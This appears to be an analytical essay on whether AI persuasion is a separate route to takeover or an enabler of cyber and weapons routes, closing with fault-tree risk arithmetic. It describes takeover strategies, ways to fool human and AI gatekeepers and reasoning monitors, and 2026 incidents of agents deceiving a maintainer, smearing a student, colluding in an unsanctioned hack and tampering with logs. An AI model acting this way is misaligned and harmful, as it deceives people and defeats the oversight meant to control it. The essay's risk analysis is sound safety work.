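Most of the experiments paid people to take part, but in ordinary life an AI must first get someone to listen. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) includes this step in its estimates. It puts the cost of winning over a voter at $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with ordinary campaigning, but finds ordinary campaigning much easier to expand. The chatbots it tested were only about as persuasive as advertisements. Newer models are more persuasive, which should lower the cost, but that only helps if people start a conversation with them.

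The people in these conversations also heard from only one side. In an election, the other candidate can use AI too. If a rival in the example reached as many people and was equally persuasive, the rival's gains would cancel out the 15,000 votes and the candidate would be back at 49%.

Competition protects people less if both sides use the same model. Hackenburg and colleagues, in their comparison with human experts, note that the companies supplying the AI could then favor one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A misaligned model could do something similar by arguing slightly less well for one side, and that side might blame its loss on the candidate or the voters.

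Many people dislike the idea of AI persuasion. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch described different kinds of campaign contact to 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain (*The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, 2026). People in both countries judged contact by an AI less acceptable than contact by a human, more threatening to their freedom and worse for their trust in the organisation behind it. They reacted similarly to contact openly meant to persuade them.

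This could lead to boycotts or laws, but it may not protect people once they are in a conversation. Chen and colleagues had one chatbot identify itself as an AI and another pretend to be human, and the two were equally persuasive. The Americans in the Harris and Trump experiment also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia. People may be less wary of an assistant they chose themselves than of a campaign that contacts them.

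### How persuasive an AI could become

Present models may be a poor guide to future ones. Some people expect superpersuasion, which is persuasion well beyond what the best humans can do. The word covers very different abilities, and it helps to arrange them on a ladder:

1. Below human level, an AI is less persuasive than a friend or a reasonably good salesperson.
2. At ordinary human level, it is about as persuasive as a friend who really wants something, or the best salesperson at a local car dealer.
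3. At the level of a charismatic leader, it can get people to devote their lives to a cause they would not otherwise have chosen.
4. At the hypnotic level, it goes further. It might be a charismatic leader who can talk to millions of people individually, or it might get people to do some things they would never normally do, by means that nobody understands.
5. With complete control, it can make anyone do anything they are physically able to do.

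The experiments put current AI above the second level for short written arguments about policy. They don't show that it has reached the third level, because changing someone's view of a tax is very different from giving them a new purpose in life.

Sceptics doubt that an AI could get far above the third level, because intelligence can't fully make up for limits on what the AI can see and do. A chess program that started without its queen and rooks would probably lose to a good club player, however many moves ahead it could calculate. An AI that can only exchange text with someone is similarly limited, because it sees only a few paragraphs of the person's thoughts and can respond only with more words. To control behaviour precisely, it would need far more information about the person's brain, and even then the brain might be too chaotic to predict.

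Much persuasion also depends on having something to offer. An employer can pay people and a friend can keep them company, but an AI starts with no money or social standing. Prisoners have years to try to persuade their guards to let them out, and some are very clever, but few succeed.

Famous persuaders also owed a lot to their circumstances. Rasputin influenced the Russian imperial couple partly because they believed he could heal their sick son, and opponents who saw his influence murdered him. If a leader's success depends that much on the situation, a million copies with the same skill would not all succeed.

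These arguments make complete control very unlikely. They are weaker against an AI that acts as a charismatic leader and can talk to everyone individually, because they mostly assume an isolated AI talking to one wary person. Hackenburg and colleagues, in the study of human experts, note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week. An assistant that does people's work and gives them good advice is very useful to them. An AI that ran a company or a government department better than any human would give people a strong reason to follow its instructions, even if it were not especially persuasive.

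A long relationship also gives the AI more information about a person. The finding that personal details hardly matter came from short conversations in which models knew little more than a person's opinion, age and politics. It is weak evidence about an assistant that has read someone's messages for years and knows which arguments worked before. In most of these experiments, participants had no history with the AI, so the results couldn't capture the trust that builds up over time.

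Having hundreds of millions of users would help an AI gain power through persuasion only if its many copies pursued the same goal and the company running them didn't notice. A campaign large enough to sway a country would leave a huge number of conversations that investigators could read. The company could also change the model or switch it off.

### Persuading a few powerful people

An AI could avoid many of these problems by concentrating on people who already hold power. It wouldn't need to build a movement or win an election, and few people would see the conversations.

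An AI that persuades few people could still win a vote in a small group by luck. Suppose a committee of ten leans 6–4 against giving an AI more authority, so the AI needs two of the six opponents to change sides. If each has a 10% chance of switching, independently of the others, the AI has an 11% chance of winning. If each has a 30% chance, it has a 58% chance of winning. If the AI lost, it could try again at the next meeting. In a large electorate split 60–40 against the AI, converting 10% of opponents would raise its support only to 46%, and it would lose.

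The study of human experts found a higher rate than either of these. Among people who began by opposing a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human. But those people had nothing at stake, and many had probably never thought much about the policy. A committee member, by contrast, has to defend the decision afterwards and hears from colleagues who disagree.

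Powerful people also have other advisers, who have their own reasons to warn them about a rival. Even a few failures could be enough to stop the AI. Little happens if an ordinary user finds a chatbot pushy, but a minister who realises that an AI is manipulating the government can order an investigation.

None of the experiments tested people like this. The evidence on whether influence can become command comes from history, in which advisers have sometimes governed through weak rulers, and from scenarios such as AI 2027. It seems plausible that an AI could do the same, particularly if officials already relied on it. How likely this is remains a matter of judgement, which results from paid volunteers shouldn't change much.

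### Making the power last

An AI that had gained power through persuasion could try to keep it the same way. It would have to go on persuading its followers, then their successors, and eventually people who had never agreed to its rule. Even a small yearly risk of failure would add up. If there were a 5% chance each year that someone powerful turned against the AI and removed it, the AI would have only a 36% chance of lasting 20 years.

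The risk might fall over time if people forgot how to manage without the AI, or if it chose their successors and educated their children. But the fading effects in the experiments give no reason to think that people stay persuaded unless someone keeps persuading them.

The AI could instead use its influence while it lasts to get people to make a change they can't reverse. For example, officials who trust it might abolish the body that oversees it or give it control of the army's weapons.

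Hitler's rise combined several of these steps. The Nazi Party never won a majority in a free election, getting 37% of the vote in July 1932 and 33% that November. Hitler became chancellor because a few conservative politicians persuaded President Hindenburg to appoint him. The new government then used arrests, intimidation and an emergency law to remove the people and institutions that could have stopped it.

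An AI could follow the same order, with persuasion as the decisive step, so persuasion could in principle be a separate route to takeover. It is much harder to defend the claim that persuasion could also keep the AI in power without force or automated systems, because the AI would depend indefinitely on people who could still refuse.

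## How far cyber and weapons attacks depend on manipulating people

People who call persuasion an enabler sometimes make the strong claim that cyberattacks and weapons plots would fail without it, which is close to RAND's claim about extinction. Finding one way to carry out an attack without manipulating anyone would refute the claim for that attack. A weaker claim, that manipulation is often the easiest way past some obstacle, could be true even if there are many ways to attack without it.

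The evidence is much better on cyberattacks than on weapons, because security companies investigate many break-ins and AI agents have now carried out several.

### Where a cyberattack meets people

In 2011 the American arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin published the Cyber Kill Chain, which divides an intrusion into seven stages:

1. Reconnaissance: the attacker researches the target.
2. Weaponisation: it prepares malicious software.
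3. Delivery: it gets the software to the target.
4. Exploitation: it gets the software to run.
5. Installation: it sets up a lasting foothold.
6. Command and control: it opens a channel for sending instructions.
7. Actions on objectives: it steals, destroys or alters what it came for.

A cyberattack proceeds in stages, and a defender can stop it by blocking any one of them. Attackers rely on people mainly for delivery and exploitation, for instance when an employee receives an infected attachment and opens it. But they can carry out both stages just as well through a flaw in the target's software.

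ATT&CK, a more detailed catalogue kept by the American non-profit MITRE, lists attackers' tactics and techniques. MITRE (2026) says it is based on observations of real attacks. A tactic is a goal, such as getting into a network, and a technique is a way to achieve it, such as phishing. Attackers can skip tactics, repeat them or pursue them in a different order.

MITRE keeps revising the catalogue. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April, it split the old tactic of evading defences into two, stealth and defence impairment. The same release added a technique called "Social Engineering", as the security company Cymulate notes. The current version, which MITRE released in October, adds techniques that involve AI. For attacks on ordinary company networks there are now 15 tactics:

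| Tactic | Goal | Where a technique can act on people |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Learn about the target | Tricking staff into revealing information |
| Resource development | Get accounts, servers and tools | Mostly nowhere, though it includes inventing personas for later use |
| Initial access | Get into the network | Phishing |
| Execution | Run malicious code | Getting a user to open a file |
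| Persistence | Keep access | Mostly nowhere |
| Privilege escalation | Gain higher permissions | Mostly nowhere |
| Stealth | Avoid notice | Impersonating a trusted person or organisation |
| Defence impairment | Weaken security tools | Mostly nowhere |
| Credential access | Steal passwords and keys | Pestering a user to approve a login |
| Discovery | Learn how the network is laid out | Nowhere |
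| Lateral movement | Reach other machines | Phishing colleagues from a hijacked account |
| Collection | Gather data | Mostly nowhere |
| Command and control | Direct the compromised machines | Nowhere |
| Exfiltration | Get data out | Nowhere |
| Impact | Disrupt, destroy or profit | Extortion and fraud |

Seven of the 15 tactics in ATT&CK have a well-known technique that acts on people. But an attacker needs only one working technique for each goal, and attackers can also achieve all seven goals by technical means, for example by exploiting a flaw instead of sending a phishing email. The catalogue is therefore evidence against the strong claim and consistent with the weak one. It doesn't show whether a technical path is open at a particular target. A well-run bank might have fixed every flaw that an attacker knows about, leaving its staff as the only way in.

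Attackers use much of the manipulation in the table to get into a network and run code there. An AI system that works for a company may already have an account, file access and permission to run programs, so it could skip the steps where human hackers most often need to fool someone. It might still have to deceive the people who supervise it.

ATT&CK may also understate manipulation, because it depends on what investigators can reconstruct. Unlike a phishing email, a phone call in which someone persuades a manager to skip a security check may leave no record.

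### What breach statistics count

Breach statistics give some idea of how often attackers use manipulation, though the headline figures vary enormously. The telecoms company Verizon publishes a yearly report on data breaches, and the Google-owned security company Mandiant reports on the attacks it has investigated. For the cryptocurrency industry, LCX cites an estimate by the compliance firm AMLBot.

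| Source and period | Share | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Verizon's 2025 report, year to October 2024 | About 60% | Breaches with a "human element", which includes mistakes and stolen passwords |
| Verizon's 2025 report, year to October 2024 | 16% | Breaches that began with phishing |
| Mandiant's 2025 report, attacks in 2024 | 14% | Investigated attacks, where the way in was known, that began with an email phishing message |
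| AMLBot, 2025 | 65% | Cryptocurrency security incidents driven by social engineering |

The share of breaches that involved manipulation is presumably somewhere between the 16% and Verizon's 60%. The 60% is too high because it includes mistakes that nobody induced, such as an employee emailing a file to the wrong address. The 16% is probably too low because stolen passwords were the way in for another 22% of breaches, and some of those passwords would have come from earlier phishing.

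Attackers got in by technical means at least as often as by phishing. They used software flaws in 20% of the breaches Verizon analyzed and 33% of Mandiant's cases. The two companies have different customers and sources, which may explain some of the difference.

All these figures describe the methods attackers used, and some of those who manipulated people may have had other ways in. If every employee became immune to phishing, some attackers would give up and others would look for flaws in software. The figures from 2024 also describe human attackers, and AI could make both methods easier. If AI improves faster at finding flaws than at fooling people, attacks will depend less on manipulation.

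Cryptocurrency companies may be a better guide to well-guarded targets, because a few employees control access to large sums and thieves attack them constantly. In 2026 hackers stole more than $280 million from the trading platform Drift. The Record reports that people posing as a trading company had first approached Drift's staff at a conference six months earlier, and kept meeting them at others in several countries. The impostors were technically fluent and had professional backgrounds that Drift's staff could verify. An AI would need human accomplices to attend such meetings, and might have to persuade the accomplices too.

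### Two attacks by the same model

The best evidence on what an AI does when a person stands in its way comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In July 2026, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, giving them internet access and turning off some of the developers' safeguards. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions.

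In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project, where a human maintainer had to approve changes. The agent researched the maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. It also sent people messages meant to get them or their AI coding tools to run malicious programs. A student in Texas warned the maintainer that the code was dangerous. The agent then tried to cover its tracks and used a fake account to discredit the student, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). The maintainer refused the code.

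Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI's explanation is that the task was hard and the agent kept looking for a way to solve it. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it had to go beyond its limits to solve the task, but agents also misbehaved when the instructions were adequate.

AISI's technical report, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, leaves open how far the agent recognised that it was acting against real people. If it believed that the maintainer was a character in an exercise, the incident is weaker evidence of its willingness to deceive people, though its ability to manipulate them would be the same.

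In another incident, the same model did not need to persuade anyone. Anthropic (2026) describes four cases in which its models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In one case, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen systems installed it in the hour or so before the repository removed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them. One of those systems leaked its credentials, which Mythos 5 used to get into the company's database.

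In both cases Mythos 5 tried to spread malicious code through a channel that other people use to share software. It could publish in the repository without a human reviewer's approval. The open-source project did have a reviewer, so the model tried manipulation, which failed. The evidence is limited to two cases, and the tasks differed in other ways, but it suggests that an attack depends on manipulating people mainly where a person has the authority to block it.

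That makes the reviewer valuable, but AISI isn't very reassured by the outcome. It says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance. A more persuasive agent or a more tired maintainer might have changed the result.

### Other break-ins of 2026

The remaining incidents at Anthropic needed little skill and, as far as Anthropic describes them, no manipulation. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and found no complex vulnerabilities. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company because the company had the same name as the fictional target. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets before it broke into one, and stopped after identifying the target as real.

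The attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was much more sophisticated. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They were trying to find out how an automated system would score their hacking tasks. One agent found working credentials that someone had exposed on the internet, and others then uploaded malicious data that gave them control of some of Hugging Face's servers.

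At least 20% of the agents in METR's sample showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. In the cases METR saw, their reasoning was always about deceiving the automated scorer, not people. Agents also asked for access to private datasets, which might have required someone's approval, but a technical attack compromised the servers.

Human hackers relied on deception when they stole $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026), whose headline is in Singapore dollars, summarises the company's account. In June an employee downloaded a tool that the hackers had tampered with. A person familiar with the case said the hackers had advertised it so that it appeared above the real tool in search results. Binance noticed and replaced the employee's computer, but the hackers had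 learned who worked on its digital wallets.

In September another engineer, who was looking for a new job, interviewed with a fake company, met its supposed chief executive online, and then downloaded malicious code. In October the hackers used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the computers of two wallet developers. Nine days later they began moving the money. The FBI has blamed a North Korean group, but North Korea denies the accusation.

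| Incident | Attacker | What happened | Did a step rely on deceiving a person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's hacking exercise | A Mythos 5 agent | The maintainer refused its malicious code | Yes, and the attempt failed |
| Hugging Face | About 700 OpenAI agents | They used exposed credentials and malicious uploads | Not in the steps that gave them control |
| Anthropic, software repository | Mythos 5 | Automated scanners ran its malicious package | No |
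| Anthropic, company with the fictional target's name | Opus 4.7, in four runs | It exploited basic weaknesses and copied data | No |
| Anthropic, cloud account | An internal research model | It used exposed credentials and a well-known technique | No |
| Anthropic, earliest incident | An early version of Opus 4.6 | It broke into third parties after failing to abort its task | None described |
| Binance | Human hackers | They stole $6.3 billion | Yes, at least twice |

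The AI agents that got into real systems did so without fooling anyone, which refutes the strong claim for break-ins of this kind. But most of the targets were easy. The internal research model could try thousands of addresses and attack whichever was weakest, and the people running those systems weren't expecting an attack. An AI attempting a takeover would need to control particular systems, such as those of its developer or an army, and couldn't switch to weaker ones.

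Binance is closer to that situation. It had detected and prevented 57 suspected North Korean threats in 2026, and the hackers still spent months deceiving its staff. They might have chosen deception because they had no technical way in, or because fake job interviews had worked so often before. Hugging Face was also a specific target, and the agents got in without deceiving its staff, so attacking a specific target doesn't always require manipulation.

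Break-ins are also much shorter than takeovers. Mythos 5's package was online for an hour, and Binance's hackers had nearly four hours before the last unauthorised transfer. An AI that wanted to keep control of a country's computers would have to spend years preventing people from disconnecting them. It could try to persuade people that nothing was wrong, or coerce them by making the consequences of disconnection too severe. An AI that can break into a network without manipulating people therefore has only part of what it would need to take over without manipulating them.

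### Suppliers, laboratory staff and launch officers

People currently control most of the physical steps in a weapons-led takeover. These people include suppliers who could refuse an order, laboratory staff who could refuse to do the work or could report it, and officers with authority over existing weapons.

Two past attacks show that plots can differ in how much they depend on manipulating people. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. It had recruited people with scientific training and used front companies to buy supplies, so it relied on both persuading its own members and deceiving outsiders. In 2001 someone mailed anthrax to American politicians and journalists, killing five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army laboratory who had acted alone. If so, he already had the expertise and access to materials that Aum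 got through recruits and front companies, and he didn't need to persuade anyone to help him.

An AI would usually be in Aum's position, because it can't do laboratory work without people or robots. Its position would be closer to the scientist's if a laboratory had already given it control of automated equipment.

Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders by comparing them with known dangerous sequences and checking that the customer is a legitimate researcher. If a company skips these checks, an attacker can buy dangerous DNA from it without deceiving anyone. Otherwise, the attacker has to deceive the company, find another supplier or give up. Better screening therefore makes weapons plots more dependent on manipulation, but also less likely to succeed.

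Dual approval means that two or more people have to agree before something happens. It works very differently from having many separate suppliers. Suppose each gatekeeper has a 5% chance of falling for an AI's deception, independently of the others. If the AI needs any one of 20 suppliers to accept its order, its chance of success is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

If it needs both of two officers to approve an action, its chance is

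0.05² = 0.25%.

Real gatekeepers' decisions aren't independent. Suppliers who warn each other about suspicious customers could lower the 64% a lot. Two officers looking at the same falsified screen might both believe it, which could raise the 0.25% towards 5%.

The 2025 theft of $1.46 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit shows how approval by several people can fail. According to a researcher cited in Communications of the ACM, the signers approved the transaction without checking its full details on their own devices. Malicious code then sent the money to the attackers. Requiring several signatures gave little more protection than requiring one, because none of the signers made that check.

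Nuclear weapons have the strictest dual controls, but in the United States the president alone can order a launch. Launching a missile takes more than one officer, which protects against a single officer who is disloyal or deceived. But the officers check only that the order is authentic, not that the president had good reasons for it. An AI that convinced the president that an attack was under way would therefore not have to convince the officers too.

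People can also be harder to fool than the equipment they rely on. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more. RAND's "hard" deception, the use of false technical data, would have to fool people like Petrov. An AI that understood what such people expected to see could presumably produce a more convincing false alarm than a faulty satellite did.

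Weapons plots may not always need manipulation. An AI might break into a control system, as RAND considered, or a government might give it a role in launch decisions. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, which would keep that decision with people if both countries abide by it. But for now, the case that attacks depend on manipulating people is stronger for weapons than for cyberattacks, because an AI can run code on a server without anyone's help but needs people to do the physical work of making a weapon.

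### Replacing the people

Automation could remove many of these gatekeepers, as Forethought argues about AI-enabled coups. Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, civil servants to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going, and their ability to refuse limits what the dictator can do. If AI systems and robots loyal to a single ruler could do all these jobs, that ruler would no longer need human supporters. Strikes and civil disobedience might achieve nothing, because machines could take over the strikers' work. The ruler could eventually replace even the people who had helped with the coup.

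Even if an army were only partly automated, a group that controlled the automated part might be able to seize power. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. The group could gain control by hacking robots the army already used, or by having AI design new weapons without human staff who might expose the plan.

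Forethought focuses on coups staged by humans, but it notes that if the AI systems were secretly misaligned, such a coup might succeed for a while and the AIs might then take power themselves. A misaligned AI could also use military robots to seize power without waiting for a human to stage a coup. Either way, the last step would not require persuading or deceiving any soldiers.

Someone would still have to put the AI systems into the army. In AI 2027, Agent-5 does this by manipulating American commanders before the robots exist. Forethought describes how it could happen without an AI manipulating anyone. Armies will be cautious about autonomous weapons, but competition with other countries could still push them to adopt the weapons without adequate safeguards, so an AI could wait for that to happen.

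Security testing is another point at which an AI might have to get past people. Forethought considers AI systems that pretend to obey the law while serving one person, and that make the next generation of systems loyal to the same person. Such systems would have to pass security tests before an army used them. If people ran the tests, the AI would have to deceive them, but it could do that by behaving well during the tests, without having to persuade anyone in conversation. This fits the weak form of the enabler view better than the strong form, because the AI would have to mislead people at some point but might need very little conversational skill.

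Automation therefore reduces the dependence on people and makes it come earlier. An AI has to keep human soldiers obedient for as long as it wants to rule. If the army is made up of robots, the AI instead needs people to make a few bad decisions about what to buy and how carefully to test it, and they may do so unprompted.

### Persuading an AI gatekeeper

When a company or government automates a gatekeeper's job, it often has another AI approve or refuse requests. A takeover path with only AI gatekeepers would not involve manipulating people, but it might require the same skills as manipulating them.

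Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, tested this by having one AI agent ask another, the overseer, for approval. The overseer had to judge a data-protection proposal, code with a security flaw, or a report that departed from its planned method. It had a document giving the rules, and every request contained grounds for rejection. Each agent could send at most four messages. The researchers told the requesting agent to use persuasion, deception or coercion, and compared the results with runs without that instruction.

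| What the researchers told the agent to use | Rise in approvals, all runs, in percentage points | Rise in approvals when the agent tried the method and kept to its instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 31 | 36 |
| Persuasion | 19 | 18 |
| Coercion | 6 | 15 |

Lies were the most effective tactic and threats the least. When the overseers rejected a request after a threat, they named the coercion 80% of the time and usually added that it had no bearing on their decision. They were much worse at noticing false statements. In the code reviews, they also accepted, and repeated as fact, claims about how the software would run that the requesting agent had no way of knowing.

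The researchers forbade agents to make things up when persuading, but 57% of those conversations contained a false claim. The 19 points therefore measure the effect of telling an agent to persuade, not the effect of honest argument alone. Leaving out conversations in which the agent broke its instructions barely changes the estimate, to 18 points, so honest argument probably has some effect of its own.

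Part of the rise may have come from persistence rather than clever arguments. An agent instructed to influence the overseer could continue after a rejection, while the comparison runs ended at the first decision. The result is still relevant because a human reviewer would also face repeated requests. The overseers were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-5.4 mini, which are well behind the best models of late 2026. A stronger overseer might check more claims, but it might also face a stronger agent.

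AI agents also influenced their equals in another experiment, where two agents did safety research side by side and one had a hidden aim of steering the other towards an unproductive topic. With the hidden aim, the share of runs in which the other agent changed direction was 21 percentage points higher on average, and more than 62 points higher when both agents were Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The incidents of 2026 include similar behaviour that nobody asked for. Anthropic tested whether new monitors, which read a model's reasoning, would have caught the attack on the software repository. It found that they would have missed it, because Mythos 5's repeated statements that everything was a simulation convinced them too. Mythos 5 may not have been trying to persuade anyone, since Anthropic found no sign that it knew its reasoning was misleading. Other monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably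 caught the behaviour.

On the message board that OpenAI's agents used, some agents recruited others that had little time left on their own tasks. They talked them into risky experiments for the benefit of the group, sometimes putting considerable pressure on them. METR also looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack on Hugging Face began. More than 90% quickly joined the attack. They recognised that it was unethical and outside their task, but thought it would be useful and were generally inclined to help their peers.

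An AI gatekeeper has some advantages over a human one. It doesn't get tired, it can read every line of a proposal, and its owner can test it against thousands of attempted deceptions before relying on it. But an attacker with access to the same model could also run thousands of tests. An argument that worked on one copy would probably work on many others, whereas human officers would be likely to have different weaknesses.

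The behaviour of the agents on the message board also suggests that an attacking AI might not need to deceive an AI gatekeeper. The gatekeeper might share the attacker's goals or simply be inclined to help another AI, in which case the attacker would only have to ask. A human maintainer or launch officer has no particular reason to side with an AI that wants something dangerous, so the AI has to deceive them.

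## How the classification changes risk estimates

Two analysts could agree on how likely a cyber-led, a weapons-led and a persuasion-led takeover each are, but disagree about the total risk. They could disagree much more about how far that risk would fall if people became harder to manipulate. Both the total and the reduction depend on whether the routes share a condition. Reliability engineers, who work out how reactors and spacecraft might fail, have methods for this kind of problem.

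### Fault trees

A fault tree works backwards from one unwanted outcome, the top event, to its causes. The analyst identifies what could immediately cause the outcome, then what could immediately cause each of those causes, and stops at basic events that aren't worth breaking down further. Causes combine through OR gates, where any one of them is enough, and AND gates, where all of them have to happen.

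*Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) set out the standard method for the US nuclear regulator. NASA was slower to adopt it. Early in the Apollo programme, an estimate of the chance of getting astronauts to the moon and back was so low that the agency avoided such calculations until after the Challenger accident in 1986. NASA published its own guide, *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues), in 2002.

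A fault tree for AI takeover would join the three routes with an OR gate, since any one of them is enough. Under each route, an AND gate would join the things the AI needs for it. On the strong version of the enabler view, every route requires the AI to successfully manipulate the people who stand in its way (event M).

When one human error can disable several components, Stamatelatos and colleagues require the analyst to give it the same identifier wherever it appears in the tree, so that the calculation treats it as one mistake and not several unrelated ones. M also needs a single identifier throughout the tree.

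An analyst can often draw the same tree in more than one way. "M and (cyber or weapons)" is logically the same as "(M and cyber) or (M and weapons)", so M could appear once at the top or again under every route, and the probability would be the same. The dispute over where persuasion belongs in the diagram therefore matters much less than whether the analyst has noticed that several routes need it.

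Researchers have begun to use these methods for AI. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) sketches a fault tree whose top event is an AI-enabled disinformation campaign that destabilises an election. Its causes include convincing fakes, overseers who fail to detect them, and a platform that amplifies them. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) adapts the broader approach used in nuclear safety, with probability bands instead of exact figures. But Touzet and colleagues find that published estimates of AI risk tend to overlook how one event's probability depends on another's, and Jackson and colleagues say that most current models assume events are independent, which is rarely justified.

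### Failures with a common cause

A common-cause failure happens when one thing breaks several components, such as a weak batch of metal or a technician who installs every valve backwards. Stamatelatos and colleagues give the example of a system that fails only if three components all fail, each of which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the system's chance of failing is 1 in a billion. If 1% of failures have a cause that breaks all three components, the chance is about 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times higher.

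Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply the same reasoning to techniques for making AI safe. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail at once in one case in ten billion if their failures were independent, but in one case in ten if they always failed together. Dung and Mai compare seven real techniques and tentatively conclude that many of the weaknesses are shared.

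Adding an AI reviewer may help less than it seems to, for the same reason. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which five coding agents, running on 23 models, wrote 48 versions of the same program, and many of the failures coincided. The paper also cites evidence that different models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable.

These examples are about safeguards, which all have to fail before any harm is done. An AI attempting a takeover needs only one route to succeed. If each route's probability stays the same, a shared factor makes it less likely that at least one will succeed. An AI that can manipulate people might have two or three routes open while an AI that can't has none, and a second route adds nothing to the chance of takeover if the first one works.

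The safeguards within a single route may also share a weakness. For example, two officers may both believe the same falsified screen. An analyst who overlooks this will underestimate the risk from that route, and the error could easily be larger than any made in combining the routes.

### Three routes with invented figures

To illustrate the arithmetic with invented figures, suppose that a cyber-led takeover would have a 10% chance of working if the AI tried it, a weapons-led takeover 5%, and a persuasion-led takeover 8%. More than one route could work for the same AI, and the sum of the three chances, 23%, counts those cases more than once.

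If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.92 = 21.3%.

Now suppose that every route needs M, and that P(M), the probability of M, is 0.4. Given M, the cyber-led route works with probability 0.25, the weapons-led route with 0.125 and the persuasion-led route with 0.20. Without M, none of them works. Each route keeps its original figure (for cyber, 0.4 × 0.25 = 10%), but the total becomes

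0.4 × (1 − 0.75 × 0.875 × 0.80) = 19.0%.

The two totals differ by 2.3 points, far less than the uncertainty in any real estimate of takeover risk. Anyone interested only in the total could reasonably ignore whether persuasion is a route or an enabler.

The value of protecting people from manipulation changes much more. Suppose some combination of training, identity checks and less manipulative models halves P(M), from 0.4 to 0.2. If every route needs M, the total risk also halves, so the protection removes 9.5 points. If M matters only to the persuasion-led route, that route falls from 8% to 4% and the other two don't change. The total falls from 21.3% to 17.9%, so the protection removes only 3.4 points, a little over a third as much.

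Jackson and colleagues point out that two risk models can produce very different totals even when the same measures would help most under both. In this example, by contrast, two analysts with nearly the same total could disagree about whether protecting people should be a high priority.

### Birnbaum importance

Reliability engineers have a standard way to measure this difference. An event's Birnbaum importance is the rate at which the probability of the top event changes as the probability of that event changes. For M it is

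I(M) = P(takeover given M) − P(takeover without M).

If every route needs M, the difference between the risk with M and the risk without it is 47.5% − 0% = 47.5 points. If only the persuasion-led route needs M, the difference is 31.6% − 14.5% = 17.1 points. Multiplying each difference by 0.2, the reduction in P(M), gives the same risk reductions as before, 9.5 and 3.4 points.

Haugen and Rausand, in *Risk Assessment*, note that Birnbaum importance doesn't depend on the event's own probability, which may be a weakness. If P(M) were 1% and every route needed M, M's importance would still be 47.5 points, but preventing manipulation altogether would remove less than half a point of risk.

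Two other measures do depend on the event's current probability. Risk reduction worth is how far total risk would fall if the event could never happen, and risk achievement worth is how far it would rise if the event were certain.

| Measure for M | Every route needs M | Only the persuasion-led route needs M |
|---|---|---|
| Birnbaum importance | 47.5 points | 17.1 points |
| Risk reduction worth | 19.0 points | 6.8 points |
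| Risk achievement worth | 28.5 points | 10.3 points |

Risk achievement worth shows how much a finding about persuasion should change the risk estimate under each classification. Suppose a test proved that an AI could manipulate anyone it needed to. An analyst who thinks that every route needs manipulation should raise the estimate from 19% to 47.5%, while one who thinks that only the persuasion-led route needs it should raise the estimate from 21.3% to 31.6%.

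*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes a similar analysis using a Bayesian network, a diagram of events in which each event's probability depends on the events that lead to it. An analyst varies the probabilities at the start of the network to see which one changes the final risk most.

Importance measures are most reliable when events differ greatly in importance. Stamatelatos and colleagues report that in many past fault trees, fewer than 20% of the basic events contributed more than 90% of the risk, and that events often differed in importance by a factor of ten or more. With differences that large, rough data were enough to identify the events that mattered. Here the difference is less than a factor of three, and other invented figures could change it.

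### Leaving a route out and counting one twice

Someone who sees persuasion only as an enabler might drop the persuasion-led route from the list. If the other two routes still need M, the total becomes

0.4 × (1 − 0.75 × 0.875) = 13.75%.

Omitting a route with an 8% probability lowers the estimate by 5.25 percentage points, because a cyber-led or weapons-led takeover would also have worked in the cases that account for the other 2.75 points.

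Jackson and colleagues recommend treating estimates from an incomplete set of scenarios as lower bounds, which can still be useful for comparing safeguards but are less suitable for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. In this case, leaving out a route also distorts the comparison between safeguards. It lowers the estimated value of halving P(M) from 9.5 points to 6.9 and raises that of halving the chance that a cyberattack works, given M, from 3.5 points to 4.4. An organisation using the shorter list would therefore shift too much spending from protecting people to protecting computers.

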